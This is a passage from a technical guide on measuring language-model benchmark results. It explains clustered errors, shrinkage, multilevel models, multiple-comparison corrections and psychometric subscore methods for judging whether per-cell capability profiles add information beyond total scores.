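Miller gives examples from tests of Anthropic models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the correlation between questions about the same passage tripled the standard error, so DROP is only about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. The same kind of adjustment nearly doubled the standard error for MGSM, which has the same 250 problems in ten languages, but raised it by only 10% for RACE-H, another reading test. The size of the adjustment therefore has to be estimated from each test's data.

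Miller's adjustment also becomes unreliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every size. Relabelling makes the groups harder to notice, because questions from one passage can end up in different cells and their new labels don't show where they came from. The builder should therefore store a passage or template number with every question.

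Running the same questions again reduces a different kind of uncertainty. Many models choose their words partly at random, so they may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its score is

(variance between questions + average answer noise / K) / n

Miller works through a case where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance between repeated answers to the same question averages 1/6. For a 30-question cell, this gives a standard error of 9.1 points with one run and 5.8 with ten. More runs cannot reduce it below 5.3 points, because they add no new questions. An evaluator who counted the ten runs as 300 separate questions would report 2.9 points, about half the correct figure.

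The same limit applies to comparisons between models. For a benchmark with 198 questions, Miller calculates that running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference that can be detected 80% of the time from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, the smallest detectable difference in a 30-question cell is 34 points with one run and 19 with ten, and more runs cannot reduce it below 17.

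In practice, repeated runs may help even less than this. Luettgau and colleagues ran models ten times on the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and found that on most tasks a model either always succeeded or always failed. In one version of its analysis of MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 71% of the variation to differences between questions and 6% to the wording of the prompt. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes to stop repeating questions that get consistent results and use the remaining runs for the others.

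Some evaluators try to remove random variation in a model's answers by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can make average scores vary more from question to question. For example, the model may now always correctly answer a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always miss one it used to get right 40% of the time.

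### Why the worst cell looks worse than it is

Readers who want to find a model's weaknesses will look first at the lowest cell in its profile. Suppose a profile has 27 cells of 30 questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 60% in every cell. The standard error in each cell is about 9 points. The highest and lowest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors from 60%, so chance alone will put the best cell near 78% and the worst near 42%.

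Computing a separate interval for each cell does not prevent this mistake. Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true accuracy, so the chance that at least one of 27 misses it is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. In a grid of 162 cells, about eight intervals would miss. If the cells differ in size, those with the fewest questions will tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of the list, because their scores vary most.

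The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. In this example, a cell with 12 or fewer correct answers out of 30 would be flagged as worse than 60% without the correction. Correcting for 27 cells lowers that cutoff to 9. This makes real weaknesses harder to detect. A cell with a true accuracy of 40% would be flagged 58% of the time without the correction, but only 18% of the time with it.

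Holm's method gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real differences. It sorts the results by p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. It then multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. In the test with 15 database queries, a smaller DeepSeek model accepted eight queries, while two other models accepted all 15. The smaller model therefore disagreed with each of them on seven queries, always in the same direction. This gives a p-value of 0.016, which would count as a difference in a single test. But five models make ten pairs, and ten times 0.016 is 0.16. After Holm's correction, no pair differed significantly.

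A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells. This suits a developer who is willing to investigate ten suspected weaknesses and find that one is not real. With any of these methods, researchers have to count every comparison they made, including those they did not publish. *Jet-QSparse* (2026), which tests ways of making language models run faster, shows 60 comparisons with other methods but corrects for all 80.

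A crossed cell also needs a suitable baseline. Suppose a model scores 60% overall, 50% in chemistry and 52% at Analyze. If the two shortfalls add up, its expected score on chemistry questions at Analyze is 42%. A score of 42% is lower than either margin, but it does not show a special difficulty with chemical analysis. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, found that audits of social bias often make this mistake by flagging a combination of identities whenever it fares worse than each identity alone. The researchers built 150 artificial datasets, each with 738 cells and no combination effects. The common rule flagged an average of 66 cells per dataset. Comparing each cell with the sum of the separate effects, and correcting for the number of cells, reduced the average to 0.09. When the researchers added combination effects, their method found 84% of them, while the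 common rule found 32% even with an improved significance test.

The most convincing check is to test the model on new questions of the same kind as those in the suspicious cell. If the original low score was bad luck, the new score will probably be close to the average. The evaluator is now testing only one cell, chosen before the new questions were asked, so no correction for 27 comparisons is needed. With 100 new questions, a significance test would detect that a cell with a true accuracy of 40% is below 60% about 97% of the time.

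If new questions are too expensive, the evaluator can randomly split each cell's questions in two, using one half to find cells that look weak and the other to check them. This leaves only 15 questions per half in a 30-question cell, so it works better for larger cells. When reporting a confirmed weakness, the evaluator should not average the two scores, because the cell was selected for its low first score and the average would tend to understate its accuracy.

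### Shrinkage with a beta-binomial model

The second set of questions shows whether one cell is weak, but a profile also requires a reasonable estimate for every other cell. Shrinkage provides these estimates by pulling each score towards an average, more strongly when the cell has fewer questions. A very low score in a small cell usually reflects both real weakness and bad luck, and shrinkage corrects for the estimated effect of luck. The beta-binomial model applies shrinkage in four steps.

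1. Choose a group of comparable cells. Suppose there are 27, with 30 questions each and an average accuracy of 60%.
2. Estimate how much the true accuracies differ. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 14 points. Chance alone would produce about 9. Because variances add, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about √(14² − 9²), or 11 points.
3. Describe these true accuracies with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A curve with parameters 12 and 8 has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 11 points. It has the same effect as 20 earlier questions, of which the model got 12 right and 8 wrong.
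4. Add those 20 imaginary questions to the results of every cell. With k correct answers out of n, the estimate is (k + 12) / (n + 20).

The table shows what happens to cells where the model scores 30%.

| Questions | Correct | Weight of the cell's own score | Shrunk estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 33% | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| 30 | 9 | 60% | 42% | 29% to 56% |
| 100 | 30 | 83% | 35% | 27% to 44% |
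| 400 | 120 | 95% | 31% | 27% to 36% |

Shrinkage also reduces the problem of the worst cell. If the true accuracy were 60% in every cell, the scores would differ by about as much as expected from chance. The estimate of real variation in the second step would be at or near zero, and the fourth step would move every cell's estimate almost to 60%.

### A multilevel model for the whole grid

Pulling every cell towards one average ignores information that the grid already contains. If a model does badly in all of chemistry, a small chemistry cell should move towards a lower value than a small history cell. A multilevel logistic model allows for this by adding up several effects:

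log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + subject effect + cognitive-level effect + combination effect

As in the regression for source benchmarks, the left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Each group of effects has its own bell curve centred on zero, and the program estimates each curve's width from the data. If all subjects turn out to be similar, the subject effects shrink towards zero. The combination effect is what remains after allowing for the subject and the level.

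Suppose the overall level is 0.41, or 60% accuracy, and the effects are −0.40 for chemistry and −0.35 for Analyze. These predict about 41% accuracy for chemistry at Analyze. If the model gets only 2 of 12 questions right there (17%), and combination effects typically have a size of 0.3, the best estimate for the cell is about 36%. If it got 20 of 120 right, the estimate would be 24%, because the larger cell provides much better evidence that the model does worse on this combination than the separate effects predict.

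HiBayES is a software package for fitting models of this kind. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use it to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, grouped into coding and reasoning. Each benchmark's estimate moves slightly towards the average for its group, and each group's estimate moves towards the average for the language model. The benchmarks are nested, because each belongs to only one group. A subject-by-level grid is crossed, because every level can occur in every subject, so the analyst has to use separate effects for subject and level. *DEPART* (2026) uses separate effects for model, benchmark and language, and estimates how much of the variation comes from each language itself and how much from its combinations with particular models and benchmarks.

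The settings in the HiBayES examples do not suit every profile. A Bayesian model needs a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before taking the data into account. For the spread between groups, Luettgau and colleagues mostly use a prior that favours values below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. A spread of 0.1 corresponds to only 2 or 3 percentage points. In one of their examples, Claude's estimated accuracy is 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, a far larger difference than this prior favours. With more than a thousand results in each group, the data easily outweighed the prior.

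The assumed spread would matter much more in a small cell. A 30-question cell would keep only about 7% of its difference from the average on the log-odds scale at a spread of 0.1, compared with about 64% at a spread of 0.5. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before looking at the data. For a profile, this would quickly show whether the statistical model allows subjects to differ as much as they usually do.

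They also argue that a multilevel model makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary, because it estimates all the cells together. This is partly right, since shrinkage moderates extreme scores. But the protection depends on the prior and on a good estimate of the spread, and it doesn't guarantee a particular rate of false alarms. A weakness that will decide what a developer spends money on is still worth checking with a second set of questions.

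They also recommend concluding that two performances are equivalent if one interval lies completely inside the other, which is risky for small cells. An interval of 42% to 75% from 30 questions contains an interval of 55% to 65% from 400, but the true accuracies could still differ by more than ten points. Applying the rule here would mean taking a shortage of data as evidence of equality. It is safer to calculate an interval for the difference itself, and to call the performances equivalent only if that whole interval falls within a margin chosen beforehand.

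Some evidence suggests that the general approach works. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods, including HiBayES. On an agent benchmark, multilevel estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups, but strong shrinkage can make an estimate stable without making it correct.

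### Choosing what to shrink towards

Shrinking every subject towards the same average assumes that, before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect some subjects to be harder than others. That is false for MMLU. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* reports that every marketing question was answered correctly by more than half the models, while most questions in abstract algebra and high school mathematics were answered correctly by fewer than half. A common average would therefore raise the estimated accuracy for a small algebra cell and lower it for a small marketing cell without good reason.

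A better method is to shrink each cell's accuracy estimate towards a prediction based on other models' results. Kawano and colleagues tested this with 9,324 questions in 34 categories from five benchmarks. They had every answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, so they knew its true accuracy on each category's questions. They repeatedly drew a random 10% of the questions, about 27 per category, and compared several ways of using that sample to estimate Phi-4's accuracy on the whole category.

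The plain score had a typical error of 8.2 points, and shrinking the scores towards a common average barely helped. The best method measured each question's difficulty by the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly. It first corrected for samples that were unusually easy or hard, then shrank each category's score towards the value predicted from its difficulty, with an adjustment for its source benchmark. This reduced the typical error to 5.9 points, roughly the effect of nearly doubling the number of questions.

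The result depends on good information about question difficulty. When Kawano and colleagues replaced the record of many models with the answers of a single small one, the best method's typical error was 7.0 or 7.2 points, depending on the model. Their estimates were also for a fixed set of questions, and the errors would be larger if the estimates were meant to cover similar questions in general.

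More structure does not always improve the estimates either. In the collection of rated chatbot replies, grouping the categories helped when the only other information was a language model's guess at each rating. Once the researchers added details such as the length of the reply, the simpler method without groups did better. They therefore recommend testing the alternatives on one's own data. To do this, one splits each cell's results into five parts, makes the estimates from four, compares them with the fifth, and repeats this for every part. Because the fifth part is a small, noisy sample, Kawano and colleagues subtract an estimate of that noise. Without this step, the measured error is several times too large.

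### When shrinkage hides a weakness

Shrinkage reduces the average error over all cells, but it can increase the error in unusual ones. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026), a guide for economists, gives a condition for when a shrunk estimate is more accurate than the original one. In the notation of the beta-binomial example, the cell's true accuracy must lie within

√(2 × true variance between cells + sampling variance of the cell)

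of the average. With a true standard deviation of 11 points and a standard error of 9, this is about 18 points. Shrinkage would improve the estimate for a cell with a true accuracy of 50%, but not for one with a true accuracy of 30%. In a 30-question cell, the shrunk estimate for that second cell would average 42%. Its typical error would be about 13 points, compared with 8 for the plain score.

Shrinkage improves most of the 27 estimates, but it makes the one serious weakness look 12 points milder than it is, and that weakness may be what a developer is looking for. To find weaknesses, it is better to pick out low-scoring cells from the plain scores and check them on new questions. Shrunk estimates are better for describing the whole profile or for a decision that depends on many cells at once.

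A published profile should show the number of questions, the number correct and the plain score next to every shrunk estimate. Shrunk estimates generally do not add up to the total score, and readers cannot undo the shrinkage without the counts. A multilevel model will also produce an estimate for a cell with no questions, such as immunology at Create, by combining the subject and level effects. That estimate is purely a prediction, so the builder should clearly mark it as one or leave the cell blank.

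### When to merge cells

Merging is the better choice when two cells are both small and hard to tell apart. Experts often disagree about which of two neighbouring Bloom levels a question belongs to, so a multilevel model's separate effects for Analyze and Evaluate may mostly reflect labelling errors. Merging the two levels gives a larger cell with a more reliable label. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which compares original exam questions with translated benchmarks, groups subjects into broader categories, such as humanities and social sciences, for a similar reason. Some of its subjects had four or fewer questions, so it treats comparisons between individual subjects as too noisy.

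A merged cell, like a broad discipline, can hide differences between its parts. When those differences matter, as they might between genetics and ecology, it is usually better to keep the cells separate in a multilevel model, which pulls their accuracy estimates together only as far as the data support.

The builder should use the labels and question counts to decide which cells to merge before seeing any scores. Otherwise they might merge a disappointing cell with a stronger neighbour, or keep a small cell separate because its score is striking. A simple plan is to start with the full grid and combine neighbouring levels or related subfields until most cells have about 100 questions. If that would leave only two or three broad cells, it is better to report scores by subject and by level separately, and collect more questions before publishing a grid.

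## Testing whether the profile says more than the total score

A cell can be large, well labelled and precisely measured and still add no information beyond the total score. Suppose every model that scores 70% overall gets about 65% in chemistry, and every model that scores 80% overall gets about 76%. Anyone who knows a model's total can then work out its chemistry score. Exam boards have the same problem, because schools and candidates want a separate score for each part of a test. Testing specialists call these subscores, and they have a standard way to check whether one is worth reporting.

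### Reliability and regression towards the mean

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) uses an American exam for future primary school teachers as its example. The exam has 30 questions each in reading, mathematics, social studies and science. An imaginary candidate, Mary Poppins, gets 29, 12, 17 and 17 right, for a total of 75. The average candidate gets 19.4 in mathematics and 78.6 in total. Mary seems to need extra mathematics lessons, but her low score in the subject may partly reflect bad luck.

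Her true score is the average she would get over many equivalent versions of the test. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from differences in true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Reliability is also the correlation between candidates' scores on two equivalent versions of a test. It is 1 when chance has no effect on the scores and 0 when the scores are entirely due to chance.

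Kelley's formula, named after the American statistician Truman Kelley, uses the reliability to estimate a true score:

estimated true score = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

The mathematics subscore has a reliability of 0.85, so Mary's estimated true score is 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4), or 13.1. This is the same shrinkage as in the previous section, but toward the candidates' average in one subject instead of one candidate's average across subjects.

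One can also estimate Mary's true mathematics score from her total. On this exam, each extra point in the total goes with about 0.31 extra points in mathematics. Her total is 3.6 points below average, so the estimate is 19.4 − 0.31 × 3.6, or 18.3. The two estimates are more than five points apart, so it matters which kind is usually more accurate.

### Haberman's rule

In 2008 Shelby Haberman, one of the module's authors, proposed that a subscore has added value only if it predicts candidates' true subscores better than the total score does. He measures the accuracy of a prediction by the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

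PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction / mean squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

A PRMSE of 0 means that the prediction is no better than giving every candidate the average, and 1 means that it is perfect. For a prediction from the subscore itself, the PRMSE equals the subscore's reliability. For a prediction from the total score, it is

PRMSE of the total = (correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

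| PRMSE of a prediction from | Reading | Mathematics | Social studies | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subscore alone | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| The total alone | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Both together | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only mathematics passes. The total score predicts how good a candidate really is at science better than the science score does. The last row shows that combining the subscore with the total improves the prediction in every subject, so a subscore can fail the rule and still contain some information. For Mary, the combined estimate in mathematics is 14.4. Sinharay and colleagues suggest reporting such combinations when they are substantially more accurate than either score alone, though they admit that a reading score that depends partly on writing is hard to explain to the public.

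True scores are never observed, but the calculation needs only the variances, correlations and reliabilities of the observed ones. It relies on the fact that luck on one part of a test is unrelated to luck on another, so the covariance between two observed subscores is the same as between the true ones. The module works through a school reading test with 55 vocabulary questions and 18 comprehension questions. The standard deviations are 6.65 and 2.05, the correlation between the parts is 0.65, and the reliabilities are 0.85 for vocabulary, 0.59 for comprehension and 0.87 for the total. For comprehension, the steps are:

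1. The variance of the total is 6.65² + 2.05² + 2 × 0.65 × 6.65 × 2.05, or 66.15. Multiplying by 0.87 gives the variance of the true total, 57.55.
2. The variance of the true comprehension score is 2.05² × 0.59, or 2.48.
3. The covariance between the two parts is 0.65 × 6.65 × 2.05, or 8.86. Adding 2.48 gives the covariance between the true comprehension score and the true total, 11.34.
4. The squared correlation is 11.34² / (2.48 × 57.55), or 0.90. Multiplying by 0.87 gives a PRMSE of 0.78.

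The total score predicts true comprehension better than the comprehension score does (0.78 against 0.59). It also predicts true vocabulary slightly better than the vocabulary score does (0.87 against 0.85), even though the vocabulary section has 55 questions. Vocabulary makes up most of the test, so the total measures nearly the same thing with more questions.

Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, divide one PRMSE by the other and call the result the value added ratio. One of their examples is an exam for doctors in training, with six subscores. The second has a reliability of 0.59, and the total predicts the true subscore with a PRMSE of 0.68. The ratio is 0.59 / 0.68, or about 0.9, so the exam board should not report this subscore. (The 0.68 is not the reliability of the total, which is a different and usually higher number.)

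They also give a shortcut that needs only two numbers:

value added ratio ≈ 1.15 + 0.51 × r₁ − 0.67 × r₂

Here r₁ is the subscore's reliability, and r₂ estimates the correlation between true performance on that part and on the rest of the test. Because noise lowers observed correlations, r₂ is the observed correlation divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the example, r₂ is 0.61 / √(0.59 × 0.93), or 0.82, and the shortcut again gives 0.9. The shortcut agrees with the full calculation on all 12 subscores in Feinberg and Wainer's two exams.

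Rearranging the equation gives the minimum reliability a subscore needs to meet the rule. This is about 0.63 when r₂ is 0.70, 0.82 when r₂ is 0.85, and 0.95 when r₂ is 0.95. High reliability alone is not enough. The third subscore on the doctors' exam has a reliability of 0.73 but correlates at 0.97 with the rest, and its ratio is only 0.8. The first subscore has a reliability of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.41, and its ratio is 2.0.

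### How often subscores pass

Most subscores on real exams fail Haberman's rule. Sandip Sinharay applied it to 25 exams in a 2010 survey, and 16 of them had no subscore with added value. In the other nine, which averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, only some of the subscores passed. His simulations suggested that, to have added value, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a corrected correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85.

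To show the problem with small cells, Sinharay and colleagues split the mathematics and science parts of the teachers' exam into three similar forms, each with 10 questions per subject. The 10-question subscores had reliabilities between 0.46 and 0.60. Science scores on the first form correlated at 0.42 with science scores on the second, but at 0.50 with the second form's total for both subjects. The total therefore predicted science scores better than the science subscore did, even though half of the questions in the total were about mathematics.

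The differences between subjects were even less stable. On the first form, 384 candidates scored 8 of 10 in mathematics and 4 of 10 in science. Only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science on the second form, although the mathematics questions were easier on average. Of the 373 candidates who had scored higher in science on the first form, about half did so again on the second.

Adding questions helps by a predictable amount. If a cell has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives its reliability with k times as many similar questions:

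new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Tripling the length of a 10-question cell raises its reliability from 0.46 to 0.72, which matches the full 30-question science score. But more questions do not make two subjects more distinct. Howard Wainer and colleagues studied a teachers' exam that divides into seven subjects or ten skills, much like the two axes of a benchmark profile. They found its questions so "fiercely unidimensional" that any set of subscores would give essentially the same information. Experts can agree on sensible categories even when the same candidates do well in all of them. For a test of computer and information skills, a committee of experts named seven areas of performance, but the candidates' answers showed only one underlying ability, and the exam now reports a single score.

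A subscore needs fewer questions to be reliable when it measures a narrow trait. Sinharay and colleagues cite a personality questionnaire whose 30 subscores have an average reliability of 0.75, with only eight items each. School subjects are broader, so eight mathematics questions might cover algebra, geometry and reading a pie chart, with only two or three on each.

### When the test-takers are models

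Haberman's rule compares test-takers with each other, so applying it to a benchmark requires results from many models. Exams have thousands of candidates, whereas the ADeLe study tested 15 models. If two cells correlate at 0.85 across 15 models, the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 0.95. With 41 models, it still runs from 0.73 to 0.92. The limit in Sinharay's simulations was about 0.85, so neither 15 nor 41 models would be enough to tell whether the cells are sufficiently distinct.

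Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as unrelated. Of the 41 models in *Beyond Scores*, 20 come from Alibaba's Qwen family, including 12 versions of Qwen2.5 in six sizes. Related models share training data and methods, and probably many strengths. If all 20 Qwen models are unusually good at algebra, they provide little more evidence than one model would about whether algebra is a separate ability.

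Models also differ much more in general ability than candidates for the same exam do. Suppose a test has four subjects with 30 questions each. A test-taker's true accuracy in each subject typically differs from their general level by 8 points, and chance adds an error of about 9 points. The table shows the effect of changing only the spread of general levels.

| | General levels differ by 8 points | General levels differ by 25 points |
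|---|---|---|
| PRMSE of the subject score | 0.615 | 0.896 |
| PRMSE of the total | 0.500 | 0.902 |
| Typical error using the subject score | 7.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Typical error using the total | 8.0 points | 8.2 points |
| Typical error using both | 6.5 points | 6.8 points |

The subject score has added value in the first group but not in the second, although the differences between subjects are equally large in both. Models in the second group are either weak in every subject or strong in every subject, so the total score closely tracks each subject score. Both scores look very reliable, mostly because strong models are easy to tell from weak ones.

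The evaluator should therefore run the test on models that someone might choose between. A company deciding between four leading models learns little from a study that also includes models a thousandth of their size. But a narrower group has fewer models, which makes the result less certain. Using the subject score and the total together partly avoids this dilemma, because it gives the smallest error in both groups.

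Haberman's rule also does not detect weaknesses that all models share. If every model scores 30 points lower in spatial reasoning than in total, the total predicts the spatial score perfectly and the subscore has no added value. A developer would still want to know about the 30-point gap, but it could be measured once instead of reporting a spatial score for each new model.

With item-level results, an evaluator can test a profile directly, without estimating true scores:

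1. Randomly split the questions in each cell into two halves, keeping questions about the same passage together.
2. Set one family of models aside. Using the others, fit three prediction lines for each cell's accuracy in the second half. One uses the accuracy in the same cell in the first half, another uses the total in the first half, and the last uses both.
3. Predict the scores of the family that was set aside, and record the squared errors.
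4. Repeat this for every family and for many random splits.

If the cell's own score does not reduce the error compared with the total alone, the profile gives no reason to discuss that cell separately for each model. Halving the questions makes the cell scores noisier, so a small cell can fail this test but still have some value when all its questions are used.

### One general ability or several

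The more closely models' scores rise and fall together, the less a profile can add to the total score. Factor analysis measures this by looking for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between many scores. On one basic skills test with six subscores, the largest factor accounted for 4.3 of the six units of variation, and every other factor accounted for less than half a unit.

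Studies of language models have found different numbers of factors. In the two mentioned earlier, David Ilić found a single general factor, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The ADeLe team's summary of its research also describes a third study, in which Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found two. In the title of his analysis, he calls them "general capability" and "claudiness", the latter after Anthropic's Claude models.

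The ADeLe team thinks that such results depend too much on which models and tests the researchers include. An ability that every model in the study has, or that none has, doesn't create differences between them, so it cannot appear as a factor. Factors can therefore appear or disappear from one generation of models to the next. The choice of tests matters too, and Burnham used mostly mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. The team also argues that models with only one to three abilities would be less uneven than they are.

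Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) provides newer evidence from a larger set of questions. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit research institute in Seattle. It analysed results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, using multidimensional item response theory. Ordinary item response theory gives each model one ability and each question a difficulty. It also gives each question a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The multidimensional version gives each model several abilities. With two of them, the usual formula is

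log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ × ability₁ + w₂ × ability₂ − difficulty

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and the weights w₁ and w₂ show how much each ability matters for that question. Ai2 did not tell the program what any benchmark was meant to measure. Each time Ai2 ran the analysis, it found two main abilities, which it named general reasoning and safety.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
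|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 0.94 | −0.20 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| IFEval | Reasoning | 0.72 | −0.34 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |

The first six benchmarks include science exams, competition mathematics and a test of following instructions, yet scores on all six track the same ability. This supports the view that a single general ability explains most of the differences between models on academic questions. A benchmark's label can also be misleading. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but its questions also require careful reading. In one, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a taxi through an app, and a model can answer wrongly because it mixes up who did what.

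The case for a single academic ability is weaker than it looks, though. Ten of the 16 benchmarks were safety tests and only one was purely mathematical, so the analysis was unlikely to find a separate mathematical ability. General reasoning also accounts for only about half of the variation in MATH scores (a correlation of 0.70). The rest is partly noise and may partly reflect real differences in mathematical skill. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

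Ai2 also used BenchMIRT to predict whether a model would correctly answer a question when its answer to that question was left out of the data. The predictions were right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler method that used only the model's average on that benchmark. The simpler method treated all questions in a benchmark as equally hard, so much of the improvement could come from using data on which questions other models had missed. The comparison therefore does not show that two abilities predict better than one. For ranking models by their results on unseen questions, the plain average did slightly better than BenchMIRT.

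### Estimating 35 mathematical abilities

*Beyond Scores* names the abilities before the analysis, whereas BenchMIRT leaves researchers to name them afterwards. It links abilities to questions in a table that testing specialists call a Q-matrix. Each row is a question, each column is an ability, and an entry is 1 if the question needs that ability and 0 if it does not. For mathematics, a language model filled in the table, and experts checked a random 10% of the labels. The 35 abilities are 22 kinds of knowledge, such as polynomials and graph theory, and 13 kinds of thinking adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, such as diagnosing errors.

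Suppose a question asks for the probability of a seating arrangement and needs both probability and combinatorial counting. A model has abilities of 0.8 and 0.4 in these on a scale from 0 to 1, and the question's difficulty is 0.5 on both. The program subtracts the difficulties to get 0.3 and −0.1, sets the values for the other 33 abilities to zero, and multiplies all the values by the question's discrimination. A small neural network turns the results into a probability of success. None of the network's weights are negative, so a higher ability never lowers the predicted probability. During training, the program adjusts the abilities, difficulties and discriminations until its predictions fit the models' actual answers.

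The researchers tested 41 models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and o3. They used the 748 mathematics questions from MMLU, the 1,351 from MMLU-Pro, and 500 competition problems from MATH500.

The table spreads the questions unevenly across kinds of thinking. "Synthesis and evaluation" applies to 59% to 66% of the questions in each benchmark. "Procedure execution", defined as carrying out algorithms or computational steps accurately, applies to none of the 2,599 questions, although mathematics exams are full of such steps. Procedure construction also applies to none, and four other kinds of thinking apply to at most three questions in any benchmark. Only five of the profile's 13 columns for thinking have more than 10 questions in each of the three benchmarks.

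The researchers first checked whether each estimated ability agreed with the models' accuracy on the questions that need it. The rank correlation was above 0.7 in at least two benchmarks for 18 of the abilities, and in all three for nine. The weak correlations were for abilities with fewer than 10 questions. This check is partly circular, because the program estimated the abilities from the same answers. It shows that the estimates summarise the data reasonably well where there are enough questions.

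Comparing benchmarks is a better check, because a model's algebra ability should be similar whichever questions one uses to measure it. Nineteen abilities had more than 10 questions in every benchmark. For 14 of them, the rank correlation between the models' estimates was above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks. The median over all abilities and pairs was 0.66. (An appendix describes a different calculation, which compares each model's whole profile between benchmarks, but the published results are for each ability separately.)

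Overall ability alone could produce correlations this high. Suppose each estimate is just a noisy measure of the model's overall ability, and algebra and geometry are not separate abilities. If overall ability accounts for two thirds of the variation in every estimate, the algebra estimate from one benchmark will correlate at 0.67 with both the algebra and the geometry estimates from another. Stronger correlations between matching pairs than between mismatched ones would be evidence of separate abilities, but the researchers report only the matching pairs.

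A partial correlation would also help, because it measures what two estimates have in common after removing the effect of overall ability. If each estimate has the same correlation g with overall ability, and the two estimates correlate at r, it is

partial correlation = (r − g²) / (1 − g²)

With r at 0.66, a g of 0.8 gives (0.66 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 0.06, so almost nothing specific to algebra would remain. A g of 0.6 gives 0.47, which would be good evidence for a separate ability. For models ranging from half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1, the higher g seems at least as plausible, but the researchers do not report g.

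They also tested how well the 35 abilities predicted whether a model would answer new questions correctly, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). If one question that the model answered correctly and one that it missed are picked at random, AUROC is the probability that the prediction was higher for the first, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Depending on the model, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.89 on new questions from the same benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 on a different benchmark. Predictions in physics, chemistry and computer science, which used separate lists of abilities, had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79.

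These figures show that the labels help predict which questions a model will miss, but the comparison with a single score is unfair. The researchers report an AUROC of 0.5 both for predictions from a model's overall accuracy and for item response theory with one ability. Because they set all the difficulties to the same neutral value, both methods gave every new question the same predicted probability, which always produces an AUROC of 0.5.

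Sinharay and colleagues argue that anyone who replaces simple subscores with a complicated statistical model should provide evidence that its scores add something to those of a simpler model. Here, a suitable simpler model would combine overall ability with a rating of how hard each question looks, since a one-ability method needs some information about the questions to be a fair comparison for the profile.

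### Predicting single answers from labels

The ADeLe researchers included a difficulty rating in their comparison. Their pool has 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. GPT-4o gave every question a Bloom level, a rating on each of ADeLe's 18 scales, and a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5. For each of the 15 models, the researchers then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from the labels whether the model would answer correctly.

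They tested the predictions on new questions from the same tasks, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. The table gives the average AUROC, with more weight on more accurate models.

| Information about each question | Same tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom level | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
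| Bloom level and difficulty rating | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| ADeLe scales and chance of guessing | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |

(The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* appears to swap the captions for unseen tasks and unseen benchmarks in this comparison. The columns here follow its other results and a chart in the ADeLe team's summary, both of which put ADeLe at about 0.81 on unseen tasks.)

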